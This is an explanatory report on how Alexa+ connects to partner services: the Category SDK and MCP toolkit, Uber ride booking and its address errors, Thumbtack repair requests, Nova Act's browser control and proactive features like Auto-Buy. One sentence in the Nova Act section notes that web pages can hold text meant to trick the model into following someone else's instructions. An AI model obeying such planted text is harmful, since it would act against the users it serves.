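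Amazon's *Overview of the Category SDK* gives two ways to connect to this ready-made experience. Partners in five of the categories use an API, while those in ride booking use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for offering tools to language models. Uber was available on Alexa+ a year before Amazon announced that it was adopting MCP, so Uber must have started with a different connection. Amazon hasn't said whether that connection has since changed.

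To connect an API, the partner has to fit it to a fixed set of operations that Amazon defines. For restaurants, these include checking availability and creating, updating or cancelling a reservation. The partner writes code that translates each operation into calls to its own API, so Alexa+ can use the same "create reservation" operation whichever company takes the booking. According to Amazon's *Create a Category Add-on Using an AI Coding Agent*, an AI system can write this code after comparing the partner's API with each operation and reporting any gaps. It may find that the API can't support an operation at all, so a service could conceivably let Alexa+ make a reservation but not move it to another evening.

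Partners that handle restaurants, food or local bookings must also upload a list of their businesses so that Alexa+ can find them. A new list takes about a week to reach live search. Each upload replaces the whole list, and Amazon rejects the entire file if a single record is invalid. A restaurant that has just joined a partner's network could therefore take bookings on the partner's website for a week or so before Alexa+ can find it, or for longer if an error in another business's record causes the file to be rejected.

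### The MCP toolkit

Companies outside the six categories can use the MCP toolkit. The company runs an MCP server, a program that offers a set of tools, describes what each one does and runs them on request. Amazon recommends the toolkit to companies that have already built an MCP server for other AI assistants. They can reuse most of that work, and they keep more control over what appears on the screen than with the Category SDK.

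When the partner deploys its add-on, Alexa+ connects to the server and registers the tools. After a customer makes a request, Alexa+ searches the conversation for tools it has already used and for details such as dates. It turns these into a short prompt, uses that to select a tool, and sends the call. If a necessary detail is missing, Alexa+ looks for it in the context before asking the customer.

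Amazon's *Alexa+ MCP Client and App Lifecycle* gives an example in which Alexa+ calls a tool named "search_hotels" to look for a hotel in Seattle for two adults, arriving on 18 April 2026 and leaving the next day. The server reports that the search succeeded but returns an empty list. Alexa+ has to recognise that the search found no hotels and perhaps suggest other dates.

Some of Amazon's advice to partners resembles what its engineers learned about merging small API calls into larger ones. *Build Alexa+ Add-ons* gives the example of a customer who wants a pet-friendly hotel in Seattle for 5 to 7 December, under $150 and with parking. The partner's tool should accept all these details in a single call. If something is wrong, it should return an error specific enough for Alexa+ to ask the customer a useful question. Each search result should also have a permanent identifier, so that when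 the customer says "Book the first one", Alexa+ can select the hotel they have just heard about.

The server must answer within 500 milliseconds. This fits Amazon's aim of responding within a couple of seconds, since three calls in a row would take at most 1.5 seconds. The limit may be hard to meet for services that must collect offers from many other companies before replying.

Another weakness is that Amazon refreshes its information about a partner's tools only when the partner redeploys the add-on. If a hotel company changed its search tool to require the ages of any children but forgot to redeploy, Alexa+ would keep sending requests without the ages, and the server would presumably reject them.

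Adopting MCP also makes sense for Amazon because some partners have supported other assistants first. By August 2026, Angi had an app in ChatGPT and was about to open one in Google's Gemini, but its planned Alexa+ service had not yet launched. Square had opened its new service to ChatGPT and Claude first. A shared standard reduces the extra work of supporting Alexa+, though it won't necessarily make Alexa+ a higher priority for such companies.

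### Who gets into the Alexa+ Store

Amazon decides which companies can build add-ons. A company first asks to join a private preview. If Amazon approves, the company builds and tests its add-on and submits it for certification. The service goes live in the Alexa+ Store only after it is certified. Amazon requires approval partly to protect customers, since these services can spend their money, but this means the choice of services depends on Amazon's priorities as well as on demand.

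Customers open the store from the "More" menu in the Alexa app. Amazon's *Connect Your Third-Party Services to Alexa+* calls the same kind of directory "Explore Alexa+ Services". Customers select a service there and link their account. If a service stops working, Amazon recommends unlinking the account and linking it again.

Amazon's documents differ on whether customers then have to mention the service by name. *Alexa+ Add-ons* says they can ask for Thai food and Alexa+ will find a suitable add-on, but the *Design Guide* describes naming the service as the default, as in a request to book a hotel "with" a particular company. This is probably because the guide is mainly for MCP add-ons, while services in the six categories can answer general requests. If so, users of many MCP add-ons will have to remember names, which was one of the nuisances of the original Alexa's skills. Amazon also plans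 for Alexa+ to suggest suitable services unprompted.

If several add-ons could do the job, Alexa+ asks the customer to choose. David Pogue got stuck at this step, with Grubhub and Uber Eats as the options. Customers will face this choice more often as Amazon adds competing services.

### Partners announced in July 2026

Amazon named its next group of partners on 23 July 2026. According to Amazon's *Alexa+ launches new ways to build experiences* (2026), the first companies to use MCP would include:

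- Lyft for rides, and Brightline, FlixBus and Greyhound for trains and coaches
- Priceline, Viator and Virgin Atlantic for travel
- Canva, Cengage, Crystal Dynamics, Headspace and Weekend for other services, such as design, education and meditation

Amazon said only that these companies would "start building" later in the year, which does not mean their services would launch then. Separately, Taskrabbit, Atom Tickets, Fandango, Cengage and Priceline planned to build services that let customers pay with Amazon Wallet in 2026.

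It is unconfirmed whether Lyft, Taskrabbit or any of the others has launched on Alexa+ since. Past announcements give reason not to assume they have. Fandango was listed in the store as "coming soon" at the end of 2025, and in July 2026 it was still at the planning stage. In February 2025, Yoshitake listed Viator among the companies using Amazon's tools, 17 months before Amazon named it as one of the first to build with MCP.

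### Businesses that Alexa+ cannot book

Even when a partner's integration works, it covers only the businesses in that partner's network. In July 2025, Del Rey asked Alexa+ to reserve a table at a sushi restaurant. The restaurant took reservations through Resy, but Amazon's only restaurant partner was OpenTable, so Alexa+ said it couldn't make the reservation and offered the restaurant's phone number.

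To fulfill the request, Amazon would have needed an agreement with Resy, or the restaurant would have had to join OpenTable. A better language model would not have helped, because Alexa+ had understood the request and answered honestly. Amazon's Panos Panay told Del Rey that the company was working on more partnerships but would not say whether Resy was one of them. Amazon did not include Resy among the new partners it named in December 2025 or July 2026.

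OpenTable says it has more than 60,000 restaurants, but coverage can vary widely between towns, so a particular local restaurant may not be included. Coverage of repair services has similar gaps. A plumber who finds all his customers by word of mouth has little reason to pay for leads on a marketplace, and Alexa+ can't book him if he isn't listed on one.

Del Rey knew what was missing because he had asked for a particular restaurant. Amazon says that Alexa+ can also respond to a request for "a good place for dinner" by recommending nearby restaurants on OpenTable. If it draws only on OpenTable, it could leave out the best sushi restaurant in the neighbourhood, and the user may not notice.

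An agent that can operate any website, or any account its user connects, could have tried the restaurant's Resy page without waiting for the two companies to agree. It might still have failed, because Resy would not have tested the booking with that agent or promised to keep the page working for it.

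## Ordering an Uber ride

Ordering a ride avoids the problem that stopped Del Rey's sushi reservation, because passengers rarely care which driver comes. The hard part is getting the pickup and destination addresses right. The original Alexa could already order an Uber in February 2016, as Darrow (2016) reported in *Amazon, Call Me an Uber*. With Alexa+, the user can also name a vague destination, ask about prices and change the car before booking.

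### From the request to the car

Amazon's *About Ride Booking with Alexa+* gives "Get me a ride to the mall" as a sample request. To book the ride, Alexa+ has to work out which mall the user means, where the user is and what type of car to order.

Amazon's *How to Book Rides with Alexa+* describes the steps. Alexa+ first has the user link an account with a ride company, if they haven't already. It then offers ride options for the destination and asks questions to narrow them down. At this point the user can correct the drop-off address, ask for a car with room for six people and their luggage, or mention being late for a flight. Once the user confirms, Alexa+ books the ride with the company. Notices about the car's arrival appear in the Alexa app and the ride company's app.

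Amazon doesn't explain what Alexa+ sends to Uber. Uber's public instructions for developers give a good idea, although Amazon may have its own arrangement. According to Uber's *Best Practices*, an app needs only the type of car, the pickup point and the destination to request a ride. It usually sends the two places as latitude and longitude, so a name like "the mall" first has to be converted to coordinates.

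The app first asks Uber for an estimate. In a 2016 sample from Uber's *Curl*, a tutorial for developers, a 2.39-mile trip across San Francisco takes ten minutes and costs $4.32, with a car four minutes away. The estimate includes a fare ID, a code that holds the price for two minutes. If the user agrees to the price, the app sends the code back with the pickup and drop-off locations, and Uber starts looking for a driver. Uber's first reply only confirms that it is processing the request, so the app then checks every few seconds whether a driver has accepted, is arriving or has cancelled.

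| Step | What Alexa+ needs | Where it could come from |
|---|---|---|
| Request | The wish for a ride and some destination | The user's words |
| Pickup | One exact point | The user's words, the Echo's address, a place saved in the Alexa app or in Uber, or the phone's location |
| Destination | One exact point | The user's words, a place search or a saved place |
| Ride options | Types of car, fares and times | Uber |
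| Confirmation | Approval | The user |
| Booking | Both points, the type of car and the fare ID | The earlier steps |
| Arrival notices | The driver, the car and the status of the ride | Uber |

Some requests involve details that the data fields don't cover. Uber's sample list of cars gives a passenger capacity for each type, and both uberXL and the SUV seat six. It has no field for luggage, so Alexa+ could find a car for six people but would have to guess whether their suitcases fit.

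### How the car ends up at the wrong house

A household may have stored its address in several places. The owner enters a location for each Echo, which Alexa uses for the weather, the time and "other features", according to Amazon's *Change Your Alexa Device Location*. The Alexa app has a list of saved places, which Amazon's *Update Your Saved Locations* recommends for traffic and commuting times. Amazon's *Learn How We Use Alexa Geolocation Data And How To Delete It* says the app can also collect the phone's location with the user's permission. Uber keeps its own "home" and "work", and tells developers to use those saved places instead of the raw address.

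Amazon doesn't say in its help pages which of these Alexa+ uses for a ride, or whether changing one changes the others. If Alexa+ reads the address aloud from one record and books from another, that would explain why the Consumer Reports reviewer got the right home address in conversation and the wrong one in his ride request. It would explain the wrong destination only if that was also a saved place.

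In at least one test, Alexa+ seems to have taken the pickup address from the Uber account. When the reviewer for Engadget's *Alexa+ preview* asked for the price of "my usual ride", Alexa+ said there were two saved pickup locations. It called the first "Billing address" and read out an address the reviewer had stored in the Uber app.

If the family that wants to go to the mall moved house last year and Alexa+ uses the old address still set on the kitchen Echo, the driver will wait outside the old house. If there are two malls in the area, Alexa+ could choose the one in the next town. BGR's *4 Of The Weirdest Alexa Habits Users Have Encountered* describes a Reddit user who asked Alexa+ for the local post office and got the address of a law firm in another town. The same user's search for branches of a chain store found only those in the next town. This is one person's account and involved no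 rides, but a ride request based on the same search would go to the wrong town.

Uber would not detect most such mistakes. Uber's *Ride Request* lists the errors that make Uber refuse a booking, such as a pickup and destination that are the same, more than 100 miles apart, or outside the area served by the chosen type of car. A trip to the wrong mall would normally pass all these checks.

### Which confirmation could catch it

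A clarifying question from Alexa+ is the first chance to catch the wrong mall. *Ride Booking Category Add-ons*, the format Amazon published in July 2026 for new ride services, lets a company return the name and full address of each place when its search finds several matches. Alexa+ then shows them on the screen for the user to choose from. But if the search finds only the mall in the next town, nothing would prompt Alexa+ to ask which one the user meant.

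The user has the best chance of catching both mistakes just before booking, when the screen shows the pickup and drop-off addresses, a map of the route, the fare and the length of the trip. The user could spot the old address at a glance. An estimate of 25 minutes should also raise suspicion if the mall is normally ten minutes away. If the old address is only a few streets from the right one, the fare and time would hardly change, so the user would have to notice the error in the address or on the map.

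Alexa+ may not show this screen if the ride company leaves out even one required item, such as the picture of the car. The user still hears the spoken reply. It is unclear whether the existing Uber connection works the same way, though Amazon says Alexa+ displays Uber's ride options and fares.

On a speaker without a screen, users rely on what Alexa+ reads aloud to check the booking. Amazon's help page mentions a confirmation but doesn't say that it includes both addresses. Engadget's reviewer complained about hearing the entire mailing address, including unit number and zip code, every time. That is tedious, but it would help someone notice a wrong address. With a shorter version, such as the street and the name of the mall, they would probably still catch most of the same mistakes.

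After booking, the user can check the ride in the Uber app, where it appears like any other, and ask Alexa+ to cancel it. The ride company also sends a confirmation email, according to Amazon's *How Third-Party Services Work with Alexa+*. Because the car may be only minutes away, the email is a poor way to catch a wrong pickup address.

### Four test rides

Four reviewers described ordering an Uber through Alexa+:

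| Reviewer | When | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Del Rey | July 2025 | He ordered a ride "seamlessly" after giving access to his Uber account |
| Engadget | 2025, during Early Access | Alexa+ booked a ride but chose the wrong pickup location, and the first driver cancelled |
| Consumer Reports | Late 2025 | Alexa+ got both the home address and the destination wrong |
| Pogue | Summer 2026 | He asked for a ride to Grand Central Terminal, chose a car and confirmed the trip |

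Two of the four had no trouble and two had problems with addresses. Four cases are far too few to estimate a success rate. Even if they were a random sample of ride requests, two successes would be compatible with any true rate between about 7% and 93%, at the 95% confidence level. Showing with the same confidence that Alexa+ succeeds at least 95% of the time would require 59 ride orders in a row without a failure.

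The tests show that Alexa+ can order a ride by voice, but that it can get the places wrong. The errors are probably the more useful finding, since two reviewers ran into them separately, though possibly for different reasons. Uber warns developers that its API doesn't pick the best pickup point as its own app does, for example by listing an airport's designated pickup areas. So in the Engadget test, Alexa+ may have had the right building but the wrong entrance, or it may have used the wrong address. The reviewer wrote only that they weren't waiting at the right spot.

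Of the four tests, only Pogue's took place after the US launch. Alexa+ passed it, but this doesn't show that Amazon had fixed the problem with addresses by then, because an assistant that still failed half the time would have had an even chance of passing. Grand Central Terminal was also an easier destination than "the mall" would have been, because only one famous place has that name.

Neither Pogue nor Del Rey mentioned whether the car came to the right place, so the two successes show only that Alexa+ could order a ride. All four reviewers did most or all of their testing on an Echo Show, which has a screen. Their results are weak evidence of how well ordering works on a speaker without a screen, where a wrong address is easier to miss.

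### Why a ride suits an API

Despite the trouble with addresses, ordering a ride is one of the easier tasks to automate. Alexa+ has to settle only three things, whereas a takeaway order can involve a dozen choices from a menu that differs at every restaurant. Uber can also give the fare before the user commits.

Uber reports whether it is still looking for a driver, has found none, or has a car on the way. It sends a separate status if the driver cancels, and advises developers to make it easy to try again.

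The quoted fare lasts only two minutes, so it may expire during a spoken conversation, for example if the user asks about a larger car, checks with the family and changes the destination. Alexa+ would then have to get a new estimate and, if the price has risen, should ask for approval again.

In Amazon's sample data for new ride services, a field called "eta" contains the length of the trip, while Uber uses the same name for the minutes until the car arrives. If Alexa+ mixed these up, it could tell someone that a car was 12 minutes away when it was almost at the door. Amazon promises that Alexa+ will guide users through wait times, but the data it requires for comparing rides includes the length of the trip and not the wait.

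### Voice or phone

Del Rey had no trouble with his ride, but he wondered how often people would order one this way instead of taking out their phones. Similarly, GeekWire's reviewer found in 2025 that tasks such as scheduling a repair or ordering dinner were easier on a computer or in an ordinary app than with Alexa+, though he didn't mention rides.

Amazon argues that voice suits ordering a car because people often do it while rushing to leave. Someone putting a coat on a child can talk to an Echo more easily than use an app. Amazon's Panos Panay told Del Rey that he liked not having to open his phone and face all its notifications. PhocusWire quoted an analyst, Lorraine Sileo, on the convenience of being able to "yell from any room", although she was discussing travel research. The case for voice is even stronger for people who find a touchscreen difficult to use.

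But the pickup location, which caused problems for Alexa+, is easier to set on a phone. A phone can usually detect where the user is, and the Uber app shows the pickup point on a map that the user can adjust. Most passengers will also want their phone with them to read the driver's messages and check the car's licence plate, so ordering by voice saves them a few taps at most.

For several weeks in 2025, Engadget's reviewer asked Alexa+ most mornings for the price of a usual Uber ride. The prices were accurate, but Alexa+ kept asking where the ride should start and end. Voice should work best for frequent trips like this one, because the route stays the same and the rider has little to specify.

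## Booking a home repair

A home repair request to Alexa+ usually results in a message to a tradesperson, who then contacts the customer to arrange a visit, whereas a ride request normally brings a car within minutes. In its February 2025 example of a broken oven, Amazon had promised that Alexa+ would arrange the whole repair through Thumbtack without supervision.

### The broken oven and the help page

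Amazon's *How to Request Home Services with Alexa+* describes a procedure in which the user does more. The user asks for help with a job, and Alexa+ lists companies or people who could do it. The user can then ask for the cheapest option, the one with the best reviews or one that can respond within an hour. Once the user confirms the details, Alexa+ sends a request to the outside service.

| Step | Oven example, February 2025 | Help page |
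|---|---|---|
| Finding a repairer | Alexa+ finds a suitable one | Alexa+ provides a list, which the user can narrow down |
| Signing in | Alexa+ does it | The user links an account, if they haven't already |
| Arranging the visit | Alexa+ does it | The user confirms the details and Alexa+ sends a request |
| Reporting back | Alexa+ says that it has arranged the repair | The device receives a notification and the outside service sends an email |

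Some of the extra supervision is welcome, since most people would want a say in who comes into their home. The bigger difference is that a request only starts the arrangements for a visit, which Amazon's wording makes easy to miss. The help page is about "requesting" a service, but a note at the bottom refers to "booked appointments", which the user can't change or cancel through Alexa+. Someone could follow every step and wrongly believe that a visit had been confirmed.

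Alexa+ should be able to book an oven repair. Amazon's *About Home Services with Alexa+* gives appliance repairs and electrical work as examples of what users can request, along with house cleaning, lawn care, junk removal, TV mounting and furniture assembly.

### A list, a request or an appointment

People use "booking a repair" for three different outcomes:

| Outcome | What Alexa+ has achieved | What the customer still has to do |
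|---|---|---|
| List of providers | It has found people who do this kind of work nearby | Choose one and get in touch |
| Request sent | One of them has a description of the job and the customer's contact details | Wait for a reply, then agree on a time and usually a price |
| Confirmed appointment | The service has accepted a date and time | Be at home |

*Home Services SPI*, Amazon's technical instructions for partners, describes the default process. SPI stands for service provider interface, the set of operations that a partner's software has to support. Alexa+ sends the partner a short description of the job and the customer's zip code. The partner returns the type of service that fits, such as appliance repair, and a form with the questions for that type. Alexa+ asks the customer those questions, gets a ranked list of professionals and sends a message to the one the customer picks.

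The professional then contacts the customer directly to schedule the work. Amazon says that most partners use this pattern and that Alexa+ has no booking to track afterwards. When the message goes through, the partner's software returns an empty success code, with no date, price or sign that the professional is interested. So Alexa+ could not report that it had arranged the oven repair, because it would never receive confirmation.

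A less common pattern, which Amazon calls "auto-match", is much closer to the oven example. The customer picks a date and time but not a professional. The partner returns an estimate, its cancellation policy and the available payment methods. If the customer approves, Alexa+ sends the confirmation and the partner finds someone to do the work. Even then, the booking may be uncertain, because its status can be "pending" and it includes a professional's name only once the partner has assigned one.

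Home service bookings normally involve a handoff to the professional, although Amazon tells potential partners that customers can book, pay and confirm in conversation, with "no handoffs and no link-outs needed".

### An electrician and a plumber

The Verge's reviewer Jennifer Pattison Tuohy tried Alexa+ in July 2025, during Early Access. In *I tasked Alexa Plus with tackling my to-do list*, she describes a job she had put off for two years. Her sprinkler pump shared a circuit with her internet router, and whenever the pump started, it tripped the circuit and cut off her Wi-Fi.

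She asked Alexa+ to book an electrician. It found several highly rated ones through Thumbtack and highlighted three. She picked one and asked for the visit to be a week later. Alexa+ asked several questions about the house and the fault, and she compared answering them to filling out a web form by voice. It then said that it was sending the request through Thumbtack's website and that she would get updates soon.

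A few hours later, she had heard nothing more from Alexa+. Thumbtack had sent the first of many emails, and the electrician had texted asking her to call or text to schedule an appointment. She had already given Alexa+ a date but had to start scheduling again.

Tuohy counted the test as a failure, although she liked being able to do it all hands-free. Alexa+ did most of the job described on Amazon's help page, because it found an electrician and delivered the request, but it clearly failed by the standard of the oven example. The test is old, but a partner that follows Amazon's current default pattern would produce much the same result.

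Pogue didn't even get that far in the summer of 2026. Amazon's list of things to try with Alexa+ includes finding a home maintenance professional, so he asked for a septic-system repair. Alexa+ replied that it didn't support that service but could help with plumbing. He accepted the offer and reported, presumably as a test, that untreated sewage was pouring out of his kitchen tap, and Alexa+ asked whether this was urgent.

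When he said it was, Alexa+ asked when he needed the work done and displayed four answers: ASAP, within a week, further out, and not yet decided. He said "ASAP", and Alexa+ answered, "I'm Alexa, not Shaq."

Pogue guessed that "ASAP" had sounded like "Hey Shaq", and asked why the software didn't listen only for the four answers on the screen. Amazon's interface should make this possible, since a partner can supply a list of permitted answers with each question. Pogue had similar trouble ordering Thai food, when Alexa+ also asked a question with only a few possible answers and failed to use the one he gave.

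Alexa+'s refusal of the septic job is easier to defend. If a partner has no service that fits the description, it returns an empty list, and Alexa+ is supposed to conclude that the partner can't help. Telling the customer this is better than booking someone who doesn't do septic work. But Amazon's examples of supported services include neither septic work nor plumbing, so customers may have to ask Alexa+ to find out what it covers.

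### How Nova Act operates a website

Alexa+ told Tuohy that it was using Thumbtack's website, and the oven example also depended on web navigation. Alexa+ navigates websites with Nova Act, a model that Amazon trained to operate a web browser and introduced in March 2025. Amazon said then that Alexa+ was already using the model, and showed Thumbtack as the example.

AWS's *Amazon Nova Act*, a description of the version sold to other companies, explains how the model works. Alexa+ may use it somewhat differently, but the basic cycle is probably the same:

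1. The software takes a screenshot of the web page and sends it to the model with the instruction, such as "request an electrician for next Thursday".
2. The model works out what the page shows and what to do next, for example to select "wiring" from a list of electrical problems.
3. After a safety check, a program called Playwright carries out the action in the browser by clicking, typing or scrolling.
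4. The software takes a new screenshot, and the cycle repeats until the model decides that it has completed the task.

The new screenshot lets the model check its work and correct mistakes, such as selecting "lighting" instead of "wiring". The same model also determines when the task is finished, so it may stop before sending the request if it misreads a page that says "almost done" as a confirmation. AWS limits each task to 100 steps and each browser session to 30 minutes.

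Amazon published these accuracy figures in March 2025:

| Test | Nova Act | Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet | OpenAI's computer-using agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Using text on a web page | 93.9% | 90.0% | 88.3% |
| Using icons and other visual elements | 87.9% | 85.4% | 80.6% |
| Using varied parts of a web page | 80.5% | 82.5% | 82.3% |

These tests measure small actions, such as setting a font size to 50. Amazon also said it had aimed to score more than 90% in its own tests of page elements that often confused other models, such as date pickers, drop-down menus and pop-ups. It put the leading models' accuracy on whole browser tasks at only 30% to 60%.

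The two sets of figures are consistent. If a request takes ten actions and each succeeds 93.9% of the time, all ten succeed about 53% of the time, assuming the failures are independent and the model never corrects itself. These figures are old, and AI models have improved a great deal since. But AWS gives no success rate for whole tasks in its December 2025 description of Nova Act, and advises customers to measure it on their own websites.

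Amazon said that Alexa+ could arrange an oven repair without supervision. About a month later, when it introduced Nova Act, it wrote that agents given a broad goal "still require constant human hovering and supervision". Amazon wanted developers to break the task into small commands and test them until they worked reliably, so that nobody would need to watch. Unsupervised booking was therefore plausible on a website that Amazon and its partner had prepared, but much less plausible on one that Alexa+ had never used.

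Even on a prepared website, several things can go wrong:

- **The layout changes.** Nova Act works from a picture of the page, so it can often find a button that has moved. AWS calls it robust to such changes but warns that a new layout or a new way of using the page may still affect it. A pop-up can also appear at a different point from one attempt to the next, just because a page loads slowly.
- **The site asks for a login.** Amazon suggests that developers enter passwords with ordinary code instead of leaving this to the model. That won't help if the site sends a security code to the customer's phone.
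- **The site asks something unexpected.** A form might ask whether the oven is gas or electric when the customer hasn't said. Nova Act can pass a problem like this to a person. In a company, that might be an employee watching over the system. For Alexa+ it would have to be the customer, who may have left the room.

Web pages can also contain text designed to trick the model into following someone else's instructions. AWS has trained Nova Act to resist this but can't guarantee that it always will. AWS also recommends restricting the model to approved websites, but that would help less on a marketplace such as Thumbtack, where outsiders write the reviews and business descriptions.

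### Whether Thumbtack still connects through its website

In 2025, Alexa+ used Thumbtack's website for at least part of the process. By late 2026 it may no longer have done so.

Amazon's guide to building home-services add-ons, last updated on 31 August 2026, tells partners to connect their own APIs and doesn't mention web navigation. Amazon's page for potential partners still quotes Thumbtack's chief executive, Marco Zappacosta, but omits his 2025 remark about "AI website orchestration".

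Thumbtack also has an API that could handle the whole task. Its instructions for AI systems describe how a partner's software can look up the type of service, search for professionals, fetch the form for that service and submit the customer's request. These steps are almost the same as those in Amazon's default pattern. They may be a little slow for a conversation, because Thumbtack warns that a search can take up to five seconds.

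Amazon's current instructions for partners retain one trace of the older method. The response to a booking has an optional field for "WebAction implementations", with progress messages such as "HANG_TIGHT" and "ALMOST_DONE". The field could be a leftover, or a partner may still use it. It is for auto-match bookings, so it is little evidence about how Alexa+ handles a request like Tuohy's.

Thumbtack has therefore probably moved to an API, but neither company's documents confirm it. A request submitted through the API still only puts the customer in touch with a professional and doesn't book an appointment.

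Thumbtack also lets certain partners place "on-demand orders", in which the customer gives a window of time and Thumbtack finds a professional for it. This would suit Amazon's auto-match pattern, but it is unclear whether Amazon is one of those partners.

### Why a repair is harder than a ride

To order a ride, Alexa+ needs a pickup point, a destination and a type of car. A customer with a broken oven often can't describe the job as precisely. An oven that won't heat may have a worn-out element, a faulty thermostat or no power because of a tripped circuit breaker. Each cause may need different parts, and a tripped breaker may need an electrician instead of an appliance repairer.

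Alexa+ has to choose the type of service before anyone has looked at the oven. A partner can suggest several types, each with a score from 0 to 1 for how well it fits, and Alexa+ picks one. That choice also determines which questions Alexa+ asks. Tuohy made the choice easier by working out that the circuit was to blame and asking for an electrician. If she had said only that her Wi-Fi failed whenever the sprinklers came on, Alexa+ could reasonably have looked for someone to fix the router.

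The price is also harder to know in advance than an Uber fare, because a repairer may have to take the oven apart before they know the cost. Amazon lets partners give a minimum, an hourly rate, a flat fee, a range, or no price at all. This makes a request for "the cheapest option" hard to answer. For example, a repairer who charges $90 an hour is cheaper than one who charges a flat $150 only if the job takes less than an hour and 40 minutes.

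A particular professional then has to agree to come, whereas any Uber driver can accept a ride request. In Amazon's default pattern, the repair request goes to the professional the customer chose, who may be busy or may not want a small job. Alexa+ can show how quickly a professional usually responds, but someone who replies within an hour may not be free until the following week. For a burst pipe, it is probably quicker to phone several plumbers.

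These differences make haircuts and massages easier to book than repairs. Alexa+ helps the customer pick a service, finds an open time slot and books it, according to Amazon's *About Local Booking with Alexa+*. It can also cancel such bookings, according to Amazon's *How to Book Local Services with Alexa+*. A salon knows roughly how long a haircut takes and what it costs, so it can offer fixed times in advance. Some home services, such as mounting a TV, are more like a haircut than a repair and should also be easier to book outright.

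To contact a professional, Alexa+ needs permission to read the customer's name, phone number, email address and the address set for the device. As with a ride, an outdated address on the Echo could therefore be passed on. This is less of a problem for a repair, because the electrician will normally call or text before setting out, which gives the customer a chance to correct it.

### What Angi and Yelp would add

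Angi and Yelp, the two other services Amazon has announced for home repairs, would mainly give customers more tradespeople to choose from. Both would cover plumbing, electrical work, appliance repair and several other trades. PPC Land's report on the December 2025 announcement gives the example of a customer who wants a new shower installed and compares plumbers within a certain distance by price, reviews and availability.

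With Angi, customers would be able to search for professionals and request quotes, but they would still have to accept a quote and agree on a time. Yelp's senior vice president Chad Richard spoke of both getting quotes and booking "trusted professionals", but did not explain whether Alexa+ would confirm the appointment.

Yelp's own assistant gives some idea of what is possible. PPC Land reports that it can request quotes in more than 450 categories, including home services. When it launched in 2026, it could book appointments only through certain partners, which covered beauty, wellness and fitness, healthcare and car repairs. Yelp planned to add Calendly, a scheduling service, that summer. According to Yelp (2026), this would show customers when a professional is free during the conversation.

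Yelp announced a Calendly integration for its own assistant that would let customers book a consultation directly from a request for a quote. The appointment would be confirmed, but it might only be for a visit or a call to discuss the job. It is unclear whether Alexa+ will be able to use this feature. Neither Angi nor Yelp has a confirmed launch on Alexa+, so Thumbtack may still be the only option for a customer with a broken oven.

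## Tasks Alexa+ starts or finishes on its own

Someone who orders a ride or picks an electrician takes part in the whole exchange. Alexa+ can also do things when nobody is talking to it, or bring up things nobody asked about. Amazon uses the word "proactive" for a traffic warning, a shopping cart filled on a schedule and the mention of a partner's service. These differ in what triggers them and in how much Alexa+ may do before it asks again:

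| Kind of behaviour | Trigger | What Alexa+ may do without asking again | What the user sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finishing a task in the background | A request the user has just made | The remaining steps of that task | A notification or the finished result |
| Carrying out a standing instruction | A time, price or other condition the user has set | Whatever the user approved in advance, which can include a purchase | An alert, a fuller cart, an order or a device switching on |
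| Volunteering information | Something Alexa+ has noticed, such as heavy traffic | Tell the user | A remark or notification |
| Suggesting a service | Something the user has said or done | Mention the service | A suggestion to accept or ignore |

Standing instructions carry the most risk, because a user can give one in December and have Amazon charge their card in May.

Amazon has promised but not yet delivered its main example of a background task, the unsupervised oven repair. A more modest example is a podcast episode on a topic the user chooses, which Amazon says Alexa+ produces within minutes and delivers to the Echo or the Alexa app. The "Buy for Me" button in Amazon's shopping app has Amazon complete a purchase on another retailer's website. It covered more than half a million products by November 2025, according to PPC Land (2026). Users asked for the podcast or purchase shortly before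 receiving the result, so they should notice a mistake fairly easily.

### Routines and ticket alerts

Sai Rupanagudi gave Alexa+ a standing instruction when he asked it to tell him if nobody had fed his dog by noon. A routine is also a standing instruction, with a set of actions that Alexa+ runs at a certain time or after a certain event. Users can create routines by voice, such as Amazon's example "close my garage door in the evenings if it's likely to rain". Alexa+ has to decide which hours count as evening and what chance of rain counts as likely. It then closes the door without asking the user, who may find out only on seeing it closed.

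Alexa+ can also suggest a routine. If someone complains about waking up in the dark, it might propose turning the lights on slowly each morning. The suggestion becomes a standing instruction only if the user accepts it.

With a Ticketmaster alert, Alexa+ may only notify the user, by sending a message to the Alexa app when tickets go on sale or become cheap enough. Amazon doesn't say how quickly the message arrives, which matters because seats for a popular concert can sell out in minutes.

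### What existed at launch

| Feature | First evidence | Available on 4 February 2026? |
|---|---|---|
| Advice to leave early in heavy traffic | February 2025: Amazon's announcement | Unconfirmed |
| Routines made by voice | 2025: Panay's example to Del Rey | Probably |
| Ticket alerts | Late 2025: Ticketmaster in the Alexa+ Store | Probably |
| Price alerts and Auto-Buy in Alexa+ | June 2025: start of the rollout | Yes |
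| Auto-Buy in Amazon's shopping app | November 2025 | Yes |
| Suggestions to add items to a delivery | December 2025 | Yes |
| Scheduled Actions | 1 May 2026 | No |
| Natural Discovery | July 2026: Amazon's pages for partners | Unconfirmed |
| "Update Me When" | October 2026: Amazon's list of new features | Probably not |

Auto-Buy orders a product when it reaches a target price, and Amazon has offered it in two assistants. Weatherbed reported in *Alexa Plus can automatically buy stuff when the price drops* that price tracking and automatic purchases began to reach Alexa+ users in June 2025. In November 2025, Amazon added Auto-Buy to Rufus, the assistant in its shopping app. On 13 May 2026, Amazon renamed Rufus "Alexa for Shopping" and listed Auto-Buy among the features customers already used.

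As of July 2023, the original Alexa had a simpler version of Auto-Buy. It could announce a deal on a wish-list item up to 24 hours ahead and buy the item if the customer authorised it (Fortune, 2023). Only Prime members could use this, according to Engadget's *Alexa can alert you to upcoming deals on Amazon*. They approved a deal that Amazon had already scheduled, whereas Auto-Buy customers set a price that the item may never reach.

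### An air purifier at 3 a.m.

Tom's Guide's *Alexa+ can now shop for you* gives the example of a $200 air purifier that drops to $99 at 3 a.m. If the user had set a target of $120, the new price would meet it.

Customers could also set up an automatic purchase in the Amazon shopping app. ConsumerAffairs' *Amazon Rufus price alerts* describes the steps. Rufus shows the current price and the lowest price of the past 30 days, then asks for a target price. On the review screen, a Prime member can tick the "Auto Buy" box. If the box is left empty, Rufus sets only a price alert.

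With an alert, the user wakes up to a message and can ask Alexa+ to buy the purifier if it still costs $99. If the sale ended at six, they have missed it. With Auto-Buy, Amazon orders the purifier during the night, charges the user's default card, ships it to their default address and sends a notification. The user can cancel for free for 24 hours.

Amazon checks prices every 30 minutes, so the order should go through by about 3:30. A sale shorter than 30 minutes could end before the next check. If a sale lasts 20 minutes and starts at a random moment, there is a two-in-three chance that Amazon checks the price during it.

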